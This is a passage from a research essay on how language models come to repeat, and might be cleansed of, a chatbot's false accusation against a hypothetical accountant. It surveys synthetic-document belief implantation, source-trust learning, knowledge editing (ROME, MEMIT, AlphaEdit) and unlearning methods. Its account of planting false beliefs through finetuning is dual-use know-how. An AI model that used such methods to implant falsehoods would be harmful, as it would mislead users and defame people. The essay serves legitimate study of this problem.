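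Two changes made the models bring up the planted topic less often. One was mixing in the ordinary web pages. The other was starting each synthetic document with a short tag that was left out of the training target, so that the model learned to bring up the topic mainly after the tag. Even with both changes, the models mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original model did. Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also reduced the mentions a lot, but it weakened the belief.

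The tag and the notices were both a few words at the top of a document. The tag affected when the model raised the subject but had little effect on what it believed. The notices did not change belief either, except for egregious facts. Such labels may be better at teaching a model when to bring up a claim than whether the claim is true.

In pretraining, other text outnumbers the coverage of Quellmarsh by tens of millions to one, so a model is unlikely to start talking about her in answers on healthcare careers. Højmark and Scheurer had the opposite problem. Their models could recall a planted fact when asked about it directly but often didn't use it in a task. They got better results by leaving out the tag and the web pages, and by writing documents that resembled the task. They give the hypothetical example of a task that involves rewriting TypeScript code. A document about European regulators'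 general preferences might not affect the model's work, but one about what the regulators require of TypeScript code might.

If resemblance matters in the same way for news, Quellmarsh's name is most likely to come up when somebody asks for examples of chatbots making false accusations, because that is the subject of the articles. A request for a good accountant in her town resembles the articles less, but her name may still come up because the request and the articles both contain "accountant" and the town's name, and few other texts do.

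### Learning which sources to trust

A person who reads that a chatbot made a claim may discount it because chatbots are often wrong. The best evidence that training can teach a model to do something similar comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023). In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, they finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

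The researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. They then trained the model on definitions, such as one stating that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, and on separate questions and answers, such as a question about xyz's occupation with the answer "queen". Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings of letters. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the second never did. For example, an alias defined as Socrates might belong, according to the answers, to someone who lived in the United Kingdom. Each tag covered about 1,000 people.

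In the second stage, the model saw only new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions or answers. Nothing in this stage showed which definitions were right. The model learned to predict both kinds of text equally well, but when the researchers asked about the new aliases, it made more use of the definitions with the first tag. The difference between predicting a definition and using it to answer a question is close to the difference between learning a word pair and accepting a claim.

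"The chatbot falsely claimed" could act as a tag of the second kind. A model encounters similar phrases thousands of times in pretraining, and nearby documents in the collection often contradict the claim. From those cases, the model could learn to rely less on whatever follows such a phrase, and it could then do the same with the claim about Quellmarsh even though no other document mentions her record. "The chatbot said" would be a weaker signal, because chatbots also say many true things. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags less reliable, the difference shrank, and it vanished when a tag was right only half the time.

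Slocum and colleagues looked for an effect of this kind and found very little. They rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and this made no difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, but that also changed things about the documents other than their credibility.

The two results are compatible. Pythia was trained on 2,000 examples in which the tag showed whether a definition was useful. In Slocum and colleagues' corpus, all the sources agreed, so the model could not learn from it that some were less reliable. The model could have used what it had learned about real institutions in pretraining, but apparently it didn't. Slocum and colleagues' setup is the more realistic one, and their result is a reason to doubt that a model will discount an accusation just because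 a chatbot made it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the effect was small, that they had no firm explanation for it, and that all of the data was artificial. The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with size, which is encouraging for current chatbots. It weakened when each training step covered more examples. In one test, the model did even better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

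Word order may affect whether a denial works. On direct questions about who an alias was, the effect appeared only when the person's name came after both the tag and the alias. A headline such as "Chatbot falsely brands accountant an embezzler" follows that order, with the warning and the person before the crime, but a sentence that states the accusation before saying it is false does not. Experiments on random strings of letters are too weak a basis for advising newspapers, but researchers could easily test this with realistic articles.

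The other detail comes from a footnote, which describes a version of the experiment that skipped the first stage and used the ordinary words "is" and "is not" as tags. For example, one definition might say that an alias is Darwin, and another that an alias isn't Curie. The model relied more on the "is" statements when asked who an alias was, but showed no such preference when asked about attributes, such as the country where the person had lived. Perhaps it had learned neither kind of statement well enough to reason from, or perhaps it was reasoning from the "is not" statements as if they said "is". In the second case, a model could correctly answer that Quellmarsh is not an embezzler and still draw conclusions about her as if she were.

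### Reading a claim and training on it

When a chatbot finds an article through search, its input contains the accusation, the denial and the newspaper's name together. A model that was trained on the article, but doesn't have it in its input, has only the resulting changes to its weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) compared the two situations in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B.

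In one experiment, an ordinary model received a false fact in the instructions that precede a conversation, then answered questions that depended on it. The model often answered as if the fact were true, but it nearly always cited the source, with phrases like "the provided facts state". On simple questions, it used the fact without citing the source only 9% of the time. Models finetuned on 10,000 documents about a single false fact had no source to cite and stated the fact as their own knowledge.

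The researchers also used a tool that translates the activity of a model's middle layers into words, and counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" turned up. In the ordinary model, a false fact in the instructions produced many more of these words than no fact did. A model trained on documents about that fact produced few, although it still reacted to other false facts. The ordinary model seldom wrote suitable answers, so the researchers measured it on answers written by another model. They got similar results from the instructions alone.

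So a model that reads a false claim can avoid treating it as fact in a way that a model trained on the claim can't. Training can reduce this advantage, though. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about many false facts, each with its fact given at the start, to make it accept whatever its instructions contained. After training on 100 facts, the model accepted new ones 65% of the time on simple questions, and after 10,000 it accepted them 86% of the time. It was more likely to keep naming the source when a claim was about events after its cutoff, which it had learned nothing about before, as a claim about Quellmarsh would be.

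Keeping track of a source is also different from judging it well. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with the choice of a predictor whose accuracy was stated. If the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its choice should change the log odds of that option by

log [ 3r / (1 − r) ]

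At r = 25% this is zero, because the predictor is no better than chance. At r = 0 it is minus infinity, because a predictor that is never right always chooses a wrong option. At both values of r, both models moved substantially towards the predictor's choice. They moved further when the predictor was right 1% of the time than when it was right 5% of the time.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found much the same with named sources. The amount that models changed their answers after reading a claim had almost no correlation with the source's reliability (0.03) and slightly more with its popularity (0.07). Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at weighing sources. When the researchers had models rate each source first, the changes followed those ratings fairly well (0.46), but the ratings were poor. A chatbot that finds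 both a careful newspaper article about Quellmarsh and a repost without the denial may therefore give the repost as much weight as the article, or more if the repost is on a popular site.

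## Editing a single fact in a trained model

Suppose a developer wants to correct a model that has already learned the accusation against Ida Quellmarsh. Retraining it without the coverage would be slow and expensive. Knowledge editing is cheaper and changes only a small part of the weights, so that the model gives a different answer about one fact. The best-known methods locate where the model recalls the fact and change the weights there.

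### Finding where the model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced one of these methods in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They began by running prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times through GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the first, normal run, the model predicted "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the original activity at a single layer and token. If the right answer became likely again, the model was probably using that spot to recall the fact.

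Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one spot, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that recovery came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, and little came from attention, which carries information between tokens.

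### The smallest change that writes a new value

Meng and colleagues treat a weight matrix W in one of these middle layers as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of numbers that enters the matrix when the model reaches the end of a name. The matrix's output, Wk, is the value, which contains the model's information about that person. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), has three steps.

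To get the key for "Ida Quellmarsh", the editor puts the name after about 50 short random texts, records the key each time and takes the average. The editor then searches for a new value v that makes the model give the desired answer, such as "Leeds" after "Ida Quellmarsh was born in". The search penalises any change in how the model continues "Ida Quellmarsh is a", so that the rest of what it recalls about her stays roughly the same. Finally, the editor replaces W with

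W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the new value and the old one. C is KKᵀ, where K is a table of keys from Wikipedia text, so C measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction among the keys. Its inverse, C⁻¹, shifts the change towards directions that other facts use less. The sign ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For another person's key q, the result is

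W′q = Wq + s(v − Wk), where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The number s measures how much the two keys overlap. It is 1 for Quellmarsh herself and close to 0 for someone whose key has little in common with hers. If s were 0.6 for a cousin with the same surname, 60% of the change meant for her would also apply to him. Relatives who share her surname may be especially affected because the key comes from the last token of the name, although it also reflects the first name.

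Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements. After editing, the model was more likely to give the false answer than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose correct answer was still the original one, the model favored that answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

ROME writes one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), handles about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference is that ROME requires the edited weights to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the total squared error, which lets it write a batch of facts at once.

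### AlphaEdit's protection for other facts

MEMIT balances the error on the new facts against the error on the old ones. In *AlphaEdit* (2024), Fang, Jiang and colleagues instead require the change to leave the old ones alone. They collect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a table K₀ and allow only changes Δ for which

ΔK₀ = 0, so that (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

To find such changes, they break K₀K₀ᵀ down into separate directions and keep only those that the Wikipedia keys hardly use. A matrix P then removes everything else from the edit. For a first edit to one fact, their solution reduces to

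Δ = (v − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²)

where Pk is the part of Quellmarsh's key that lies in the unused directions and ‖Pk‖ is its length. The edit moves the old value a fraction ‖Pk‖² / (1 + ‖Pk‖²) of the way to the new one. If ‖Pk‖² is 9, it goes 90% of the way, but if her key looks so much like the Wikipedia keys that ‖Pk‖² is only 0.25, it goes 20%.

The guarantee covers only the sampled facts, so it does not cover other small-town accountants who are not on Wikipedia. Even for the sampled facts it is approximate, because few directions are completely unused. Fang and colleagues report that after 2,000 successive edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the success rate was 98.9%, or 94.2% with reworded prompts. The score for leaving similar subjects unchanged fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. MEMIT did worse on all three measures, with 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6%.

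### An accusation has no true value to write in

These methods work on facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object. When ChatGPT placed Jonathan Turley at Georgetown University, an edit could have replaced "Georgetown" with "George Washington". The harassment accusation has no such replacement, because he did not harass any student.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between edits that replace one object with another and edits that add an object where the model had none or had an incomplete list. Quellmarsh needs the opposite of the second kind, an edit that removes the only entry from a list of convictions. To make that edit with ROME, an editor still has to choose words for the model to produce.

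| Edit | What it would probably leave behind |
|---|---|
| "Quellmarsh was convicted of" → "fraud" | A new false accusation |
| "Quellmarsh was convicted of" → "nothing" | An odd sentence that answers one question, with the link to embezzlement possibly intact elsewhere |
| "Quellmarsh is known for" → "accounting" | A true statement that may not affect questions about her record |
| "The one who falsely accused Quellmarsh of embezzlement was" → "a chatbot" | A true statement that may tie her name more closely to the crime |
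| "Quellmarsh was not convicted of" → "embezzlement" | Possibly the accusation itself |

These are predictions from how the method works, but the last row has experimental support. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues tested nine editing methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one example, they edited a model to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English instead of French. The model then also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When they wrote the edit as "is not English", the model still answered "English", with or without "not" in the question. All nine methods failed on negated questions in all four datasets. The methods also did much worse when the model was asked whether the new statement was true or false than when it was asked to complete the statement.

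Word order helps explain this, because a language model processes text from left to right. When it reaches the end of "Quellmarsh", it has not yet processed "was convicted of" or "was never convicted of", so the key is the same in both cases and the edited matrix returns the same value. Later layers could still combine that value with the word "never", but the edit does not train them to. An edit could therefore have much the same effect as finetuning on the plain statements about Andoria and Copperton, which linked two words without teaching the model what "not" changed.

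Removing Quellmarsh's name from a list of accountants who embezzled would be harder still. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. Volokh's request for examples of professors who had harassed students went in the second direction, from the offence to the name. To correct that kind of answer, an editor would have to replace Quellmarsh with an accountant who really did embezzle.

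Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) describe a related difficulty in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. Learning that a statement is false often leaves many possibilities open. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, for example, it would be unclear where the model should place them. Quellmarsh's case is easier in one respect, since people know the right answer, but that answer is the absence of a conviction, which is hard to express as an object.

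An edit also lacks the context that helps people judge a claim, such as who made it and on what evidence. Hase and colleagues add that a model trained on many authors may not have a single set of beliefs. It might instead reproduce what different kinds of writers would say. An edit could then correct an encyclopedia-style answer about Quellmarsh but not one written like a forum post.

### Tests on errors that models really make

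The high scores for ROME and AlphaEdit came largely from replacing true answers with false ones. Hase and colleagues criticise this practice and cite earlier evidence that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting errors.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, tested editing on questions that models had answered wrongly. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and about 2,000 questions for each, so every model started with a score of 0%. On older tests, one of the models had answered between 37% and 61% of the questions correctly before any editing, which made editing look more effective than it was. A constrained form of finetuning that had scored nearly 100% on those tests corrected only about 60% of the errors in two of the models. MEMIT's score fell by a similar amount.

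Huang and colleagues also tested other facts about the same subject. After correcting the name of OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, they asked who its chief executive was. In two of the models, five of the seven methods left fewer than 40% of these other answers unchanged. This fits how ROME works, because every question that names Quellmarsh produces much the same key. A correction to her criminal record could therefore change the model's answers about her birthplace or employer. Because she is so obscure, some of those answers would already have been wrong, but the new ones might not be better.

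In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues found that part of the problem was how researchers scored answers. Earlier tests fed the model the correct words as it wrote and cut its answer off at the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues let a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write freely, six methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on real questions, compared with about 96% under the old scoring. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. Two newer methods did very badly, mainly because the models gave the right answer and then added something false. An edited model could likewise say that Quellmarsh has no convictions and then describe her trial.

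Unlike Huang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits. The two results can be reconciled because Yang and colleagues checked unrelated questions, such as when London's clock tower was built, whereas Huang and colleagues asked about the person or organisation whose details they had edited. A single edit about Quellmarsh probably does little harm to the model as a whole, but more to its other answers about Quellmarsh.

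### Consequences of the edited fact

If an edit removes the claim that Quellmarsh was convicted from a model's answers, the claim that she served a sentence should disappear too. Cohen and colleagues call such consequences ripple effects. They ran six kinds of tests, including whether a change carries over to another version of the same name and whether the model can combine the new fact with others it has learned. They counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, the editing methods averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the set of facts.

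The detailed results are somewhat more encouraging for Quellmarsh than the averages. Edits almost always carried over to other versions of a name, so a correction to "Ida Quellmarsh" might well reach "I. M. Quellmarsh". Edited models also got logical consequences right more often for randomly chosen subjects than for popular ones. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy was 53.8% for the random group and 5.5% for the popular one, perhaps because models connect popular subjects to many more facts.

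When Cohen and colleagues examined failures by hand, the edited models had usually switched to a wrong or irrelevant answer, or said the answer was unknown. They repeated the old answer in at most about a third of the failures. The benchmark counts "unknown" as a failure, but it would be a considerable improvement as an answer to a question about Quellmarsh's prison sentence.

Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights, beating ROME by an average of 29 percentage points on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. But Huang and colleagues found that models corrected through the prompt easily dropped the correction when a user insisted it was wrong. When corrected with ROME or MEMIT, two of their three models kept the new answer through ten rounds of such pressure.

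Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on much larger changes, using the same 24 false accounts that they implanted by finetuning on synthetic documents. They split each account into single-sentence claims and rewrote every claim as a subject, an old object and a new object. After the edits, the 70-billion-parameter Llama often picked up one aspect or consequence of the false account but did not apply the account to related tasks. Generating many more rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve the results.

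Slocum and colleagues' attempts to write better edits show why a complicated fact is a poor fit for the method. Short sentences worked best, but "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" leaves unclear which amendment passed. Adding the missing context made the sentence clearer but the key less precise, because the key at the end of a subject also contains information about all the words before it. The researchers were inserting falsehoods, so they did not test corrections. But the truth about Quellmarsh also involves several connected facts, so using AlphaEdit would require splitting it into pieces, one of which might be that she was accused of embezzlement.

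### Thousands of corrections to one model

A company with hundreds of millions of users would receive multiple complaints. The simplest approach is to edit the model as each complaint arrives, but the changes accumulate in the same few matrices. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tracked this in GPT-J, where successive ROME and MEMIT edits increasingly disturbed other facts. MEMIT lost just over a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME. Yang and colleagues, who judged the complete answers, found that average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits.

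AlphaEdit postpones the problem. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports a run of 10,000 successive edits in which AlphaEdit clearly outperformed MEMIT, but both methods failed after only 2,000 edits. The models then performed badly on the edited facts and on a general language test. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links such failures to damage in a few dominant directions of the weight matrices, on which the model's general abilities depend. Protecting those directions improved results in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

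A simpler solution may be for a developer to keep a list of corrections and, whenever the list grows, apply all of it to a clean copy of the original model. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* found that making 10,000 edits together still worked. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits take about 9 hours on GPT-J and 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model, so a weekly update looks feasible for models of that size.

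Quellmarsh alone might need several edits, covering the conviction, the sentence and the charity. A handful seems manageable. In *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), accuracy on the first of five edited facts fell only from 55.0% to 53.5% after the other four edits, although 55% was not high to begin with. Longer series of edits on one subject are harder. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces a method designed for them, but the method's overall score on an 8-billion-parameter Llama still fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40.

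### When an edit is still worth making

The best argument for editing is speed. At the rates above, each MEMIT edit takes one to four seconds, while Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 per fact generating documents, before any finetuning. A developer could make an edit on the day Quellmarsh complained, without finding the articles in the training data or waiting for the next model. A single edit also appears to do little damage to unrelated answers, which is hard to guarantee with broader retraining.

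Editing is most promising when a short true detail can replace a single wrong one, such as Turley's university or Martin Bernklau's profession. For Quellmarsh, I expect an edit would suppress the accusation when someone asked the question the editor had in mind, but would be much less reliable when someone asked for a list of dishonest accountants. A developer would need to test both kinds of question, including negated ones, before telling her the problem was solved.

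An edit can also leave evidence in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that the pattern left by ROME can reveal which layer and relation an editor changed. If a company released the edited weights, an outsider might discover that someone had altered what the model said about criminal convictions.

The correction would apply only to that model. A successor trained from scratch develops its own keys and values, so the developer cannot copy the old edit across. The developer would have to test the new model for the accusation and, if necessary, calculate a new edit. Quellmarsh would also have to persuade every other developer whose model had learned the accusation to do the same, since she has no access to their weights. None of these edits would remove the articles from the web, where the next crawler could collect them again.

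## Unlearning what a model associates with a person

Editing a model requires a new answer to replace the old one, but a false accusation has no true counterpart to use. Unlearning only requires the developer to specify what the model should forget. It is further training meant to remove the effect of chosen texts or facts, which researchers call the forget set.

### Forgetting a person or forgetting an accusation

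A developer might want the model to forget everything about Ida Quellmarsh, so that it responds to her name as it would to one absent from its training data. Or the developer might want to remove only the embezzlement accusation and keep the rest, such as her profession and her town. Removing everything would suit a private person who would rather chatbots had no information about her, but not Jonathan Turley, because the model would lose all its information about his career along with the accusation.

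The usual definition of success fits neither of them well. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) define the aim as a model that behaves as if its developer had retrained it from scratch without the forget set. Retraining is too expensive, so unlearning methods try to approximate the result. But the first chatbot accused Quellmarsh before any coverage existed. A model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the coverage could generate the same accusation again, now without her denial to correct it. Unlearning can at best undo what the coverage added. To protect her from the original error, the model also has to respond that it can't identify her.

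### Running the training backwards

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by making a text less probable. For prompts x and continuations y from the forget set, it lowers

L(GA) = average of log p(y | x)

If x is "Ida Quellmarsh was convicted of" and y is "embezzlement", each step makes the model less likely to finish the sentence that way.

This process has no natural end, because log p falls towards minus infinity as p approaches zero, and the loss falls with it. The updates to the weights stay large even after the model has forgotten the claim, and those weights also help produce everything else it writes. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's general abilities soon dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

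Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only the worse ones. Its loss is

L(NPO) = (2/β) × average of log [1 + (p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))^β]

where p₀ is the probability before unlearning and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. The push on the weights is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by

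w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)

At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and the two methods behave identically. If β is 1 and the accusation's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, w is about 0.02 and training barely lowers that probability further. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

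NPO slows the damage to other knowledge but doesn't prevent it. An article about Quellmarsh consists mostly of ordinary words, and making the whole article less probable also makes "accountant" and "charity" less probable in similar sentences. Researchers therefore add a penalty:

total loss = forgetting loss + λ × average of −log p(y | x) over other texts

The other texts are the retain set, and λ determines how heavily damage to them is weighted. Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each, which they first taught to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They then tried to make the model forget 20 of the authors. Only NPO with the penalty produced a model that kept most of its other abilities and gave answers statistically close to those of a model that had never learned about the 20. A moderate penalty also improved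 the forgetting. The researchers suspect that it helps the model keep its sentence patterns while it loses the specific facts.

### Whether the truth comes back

When a model unlearns a false belief, it may or may not recover the true one it held before. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, of which the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 initially got 65.8% right. They wrote plausible false versions of the facts, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, and used GPT-4 to write 3,000 passages containing them, with each false fact appearing about 60 times. After finetuning the model on these passages, they applied three unlearning methods and tested it on the facts again. The methods used the false passages and some ordinary web text, but no list of correct answers.

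On their own, the false facts lowered accuracy by only about 4 percentage points. When each passage also contained five true facts about unrelated subjects, accuracy fell by 21 points. Rezaei and colleagues found this surprising, and point out that the extra facts made the passages longer and more varied. A news report also surrounds an accusation with accurate details about other things, so a model may learn the accusation more readily from a report than from a bare statement of it.

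With four unrelated facts per passage, accuracy fell to 45.7%. NPO brought it back to 63.4%, while gradient ascent lowered it further, to 35.3%. The third method pushes the model's predictions on the false passages as far as possible from what they were, as measured by KL divergence. Accuracy with this method ended at about 42%. The next table covers only the questions that the model answered correctly at first and got wrong after the false passages.

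| Method | Original answer returned | New wrong answer | False answer stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL divergence | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

All three methods usually stopped the model from giving the planted answer, such as the United States for Mandela's birthplace. But gradient ascent mostly replaced it with another wrong answer. It also ruined 32% of the answers that had stayed correct despite the false passages, compared with under 4% for NPO. NPO's results suggest that the false passages had hidden the original facts without erasing them.

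Unlearning worked much less well in a second test that also involved Mandela. The researchers took Wikipedia passages and replaced common names with those of five famous people, changing every "John" to "Nelson Mandela", for example. After training on these passages, the model's accuracy about the five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%. None of the unlearning methods helped much, leaving accuracy between 28% and 32%. A model could similarly confuse a court reporter like Martin Bernklau with many defendants if it trained on text that attached his name to their lives. That confusion would be harder to undo than one clearly stated false fact.

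Even the successful test was run under favourable conditions, because Rezaei and colleagues had the exact passages that had caused the model's errors and unlearned them using the same small set of added weights that had been trained on them. When a model learns a claim somewhere in pretraining, its developer has neither the passages nor the weights isolated in this way.

A more basic problem for Quellmarsh is that the model originally learned little about her, so unlearning has little to recover. The original answers returned most often for kinds of fact that the model had learned well, such as citizenship and languages. They mostly failed to return for causes of death and awards, where the model was more likely to replace the planted answer with a different wrong one. Unlearning might well bring back Turley's university, but it probably would not bring back Quellmarsh's clean record, since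 the model never learned about it.

The false passages also contained no denials. If a developer used the news reports about Quellmarsh as the forget set, gradient ascent would make "falsely" and "the chatbot claimed" less probable along with "embezzlement". Including only the accusation might be better. In the Mandela experiments, removing the unrelated facts from the forget set raised accuracy from about 42% to 58% for the KL method and from 35% to 48% for gradient ascent, though it made little difference for NPO.

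### Removing a whole person

Even to remove everything a model associates with a person, the developer has to decide which facts belong to that person. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Stephen King. After unlearning, the model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

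Their benchmark covers 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, with 13,131 test questions about them and 11,379 about closely related subjects. The developer gets only the person's name. The model writes texts about the person to serve as the forget set, so the developer doesn't have to search a vast training collection for every relevant document. The table gives average results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that forgot one person at a time. Each score is the percentage of the correct answer's words that the model reproduced in order.

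| Method | Filling in a blank | Direct question | Tricks to extract the fact | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Training to say "I do not know the answer" | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| An instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |

Testing a model in only one way can be misleading. The model that learned to say "I do not know the answer" revealed very little when asked directly, yet it could still complete most sentences about the person. Such a model would refuse to tell a client whether Quellmarsh had a criminal record, but it might include the accusation if asked to finish a draft profile.

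The instruction hid the facts best, although it changed no weights and worked much less well on a smaller model. It also did the most harm to answers about related subjects. Jin and colleagues found that asking questions that give a fact and ask for the person's name was among the more effective ways of recovering facts after unlearning. Volokh's request was of this kind, so unlearning would need to be tested on such requests too.

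Making a model forget several people at once was harder. Gradient ascent began to severely damage the model at 30 people, and NPO could not make the model fully forget the people while preserving its other knowledge. A company that receives thousands of complaints would need a method that works much better on large groups.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, made a model forget up to 100 people at once. They chose people with Wikipedia pages but excluded the most famous, because too many other facts involve them. Their method improves on an earlier one that made a model forget Harry Potter by training it on predictions about characters with other names.

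To make a model forget the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, the method takes a sentence such as "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in" and replaces his name with another, such as Paul Marston. The original model is then told to use what it knows about Marston and predicts the next word. If Marston's name appears in the prediction, the method changes it back to Wattenbach. After repeating this with 20 names, it averages the predictions and trains the model to give that average for the original sentence. Other names in the text stay the same, so the model can still learn that the town of Rantzau is in Holstein.

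Liu and colleagues justify the averaging with the same kind of causal formula that Elazar and colleagues applied to word counts. Here the formula sums over the possible facts of Wattenbach's life, which normally influence both the text so far and the next word. Averaging over these possible lives removes that influence, and each substitute name supplies one of them.

The substitutes were born in many different places, so no single town keeps a high probability in the average, and an admission of ignorance becomes relatively more likely. For over 90% of questions about the forgotten people, the trained models indicated that the information was unavailable, although the researchers had trained them only on altered predictions for Wikipedia pages and never on refusals. On TOFU, however, a version with a single substitute name came closer to a model that had never learned about the authors, because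 that model guessed more confidently. Behaving as if one had never read a text is therefore a different goal from admitting ignorance, which is what Quellmarsh needs.

The method might still fail on some questions about her. It removes what the model links to her name, but the original guess came largely from her profession. If a sentence begins "Ida Quellmarsh, an accountant, was convicted of", changing the name doesn't remove the words that suggest embezzlement. The model might predict embezzlement for all 20 substitute names, and averaging those predictions would preserve it. The method should work better on an open question about who she is.

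### How removal can create a new false claim

After a model unlearns an answer, it has to produce something else in its place. Suppose a user asks a model which crime Quellmarsh committed, and it gives the answers below with the probabilities shown. Unlearning then removes "embezzlement" and leaves the relative odds of the other answers unchanged.

| Answer | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
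|---|---|---|
| Embezzlement | 60% | 0% |
| Fraud | 20% | 50% |
| Theft | 10% | 25% |
| She has no convictions | 10% | 25% |

The unlearning scored perfectly on its own measure, but three quarters of the answers still contain a criminal accusation against her. The new accusations have no source, so they are fabricated too.

Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give examples of this with real people. Their method, PURGE, begins with a list of 50 terms closely connected to the person. The model writes several answers to the same question, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains none of the terms and 0 otherwise. Training then favours each answer according to

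advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + a tiny constant)

If one of four answers avoids the terms, it gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the other three get about −0.6. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Zaradoukas and colleagues present false answers from a 3.8-billion-parameter model as examples of the unlearning method PURGE working. Before unlearning, the model correctly gave *Carrie* as the title of Stephen King's first published novel. Afterward, it gave *The Sun Also Rises*, which is by Ernest Hemingway. Its answer for Cindy Crawford's university changed from Northwestern to the University of Texas at Austin, and its answer for Marie Osmond's first single changed from "Paper Roses" to "Paper Rosie".

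This happens because "I don't know" and *The Sun Also Rises* both avoid the forbidden terms and so earn the same reward. A model that usually answers such questions with a title needs to change less to give another title than to start refusing, and the penalty for changing favours the smaller change. For Quellmarsh, a list of forbidden terms that included "embezzlement" but not "fraud" could lead the model to accuse her of fraud instead. A longer list might prevent that, but if it included every crime, the model would be penalised even for denying that she had committed one.

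Jin and colleagues found that gradient ascent and NPO also inclined models towards a wrong answer, whereas refusal training and the instruction usually led to a refusal. They also tested a method that trains the model to favour invented descriptions of a person over the ones it has learned. This lowered the model's score on a general trivia test from 53.5 to 25.8, so training it to make things up about one person seems to have led it to do the same on unrelated questions.

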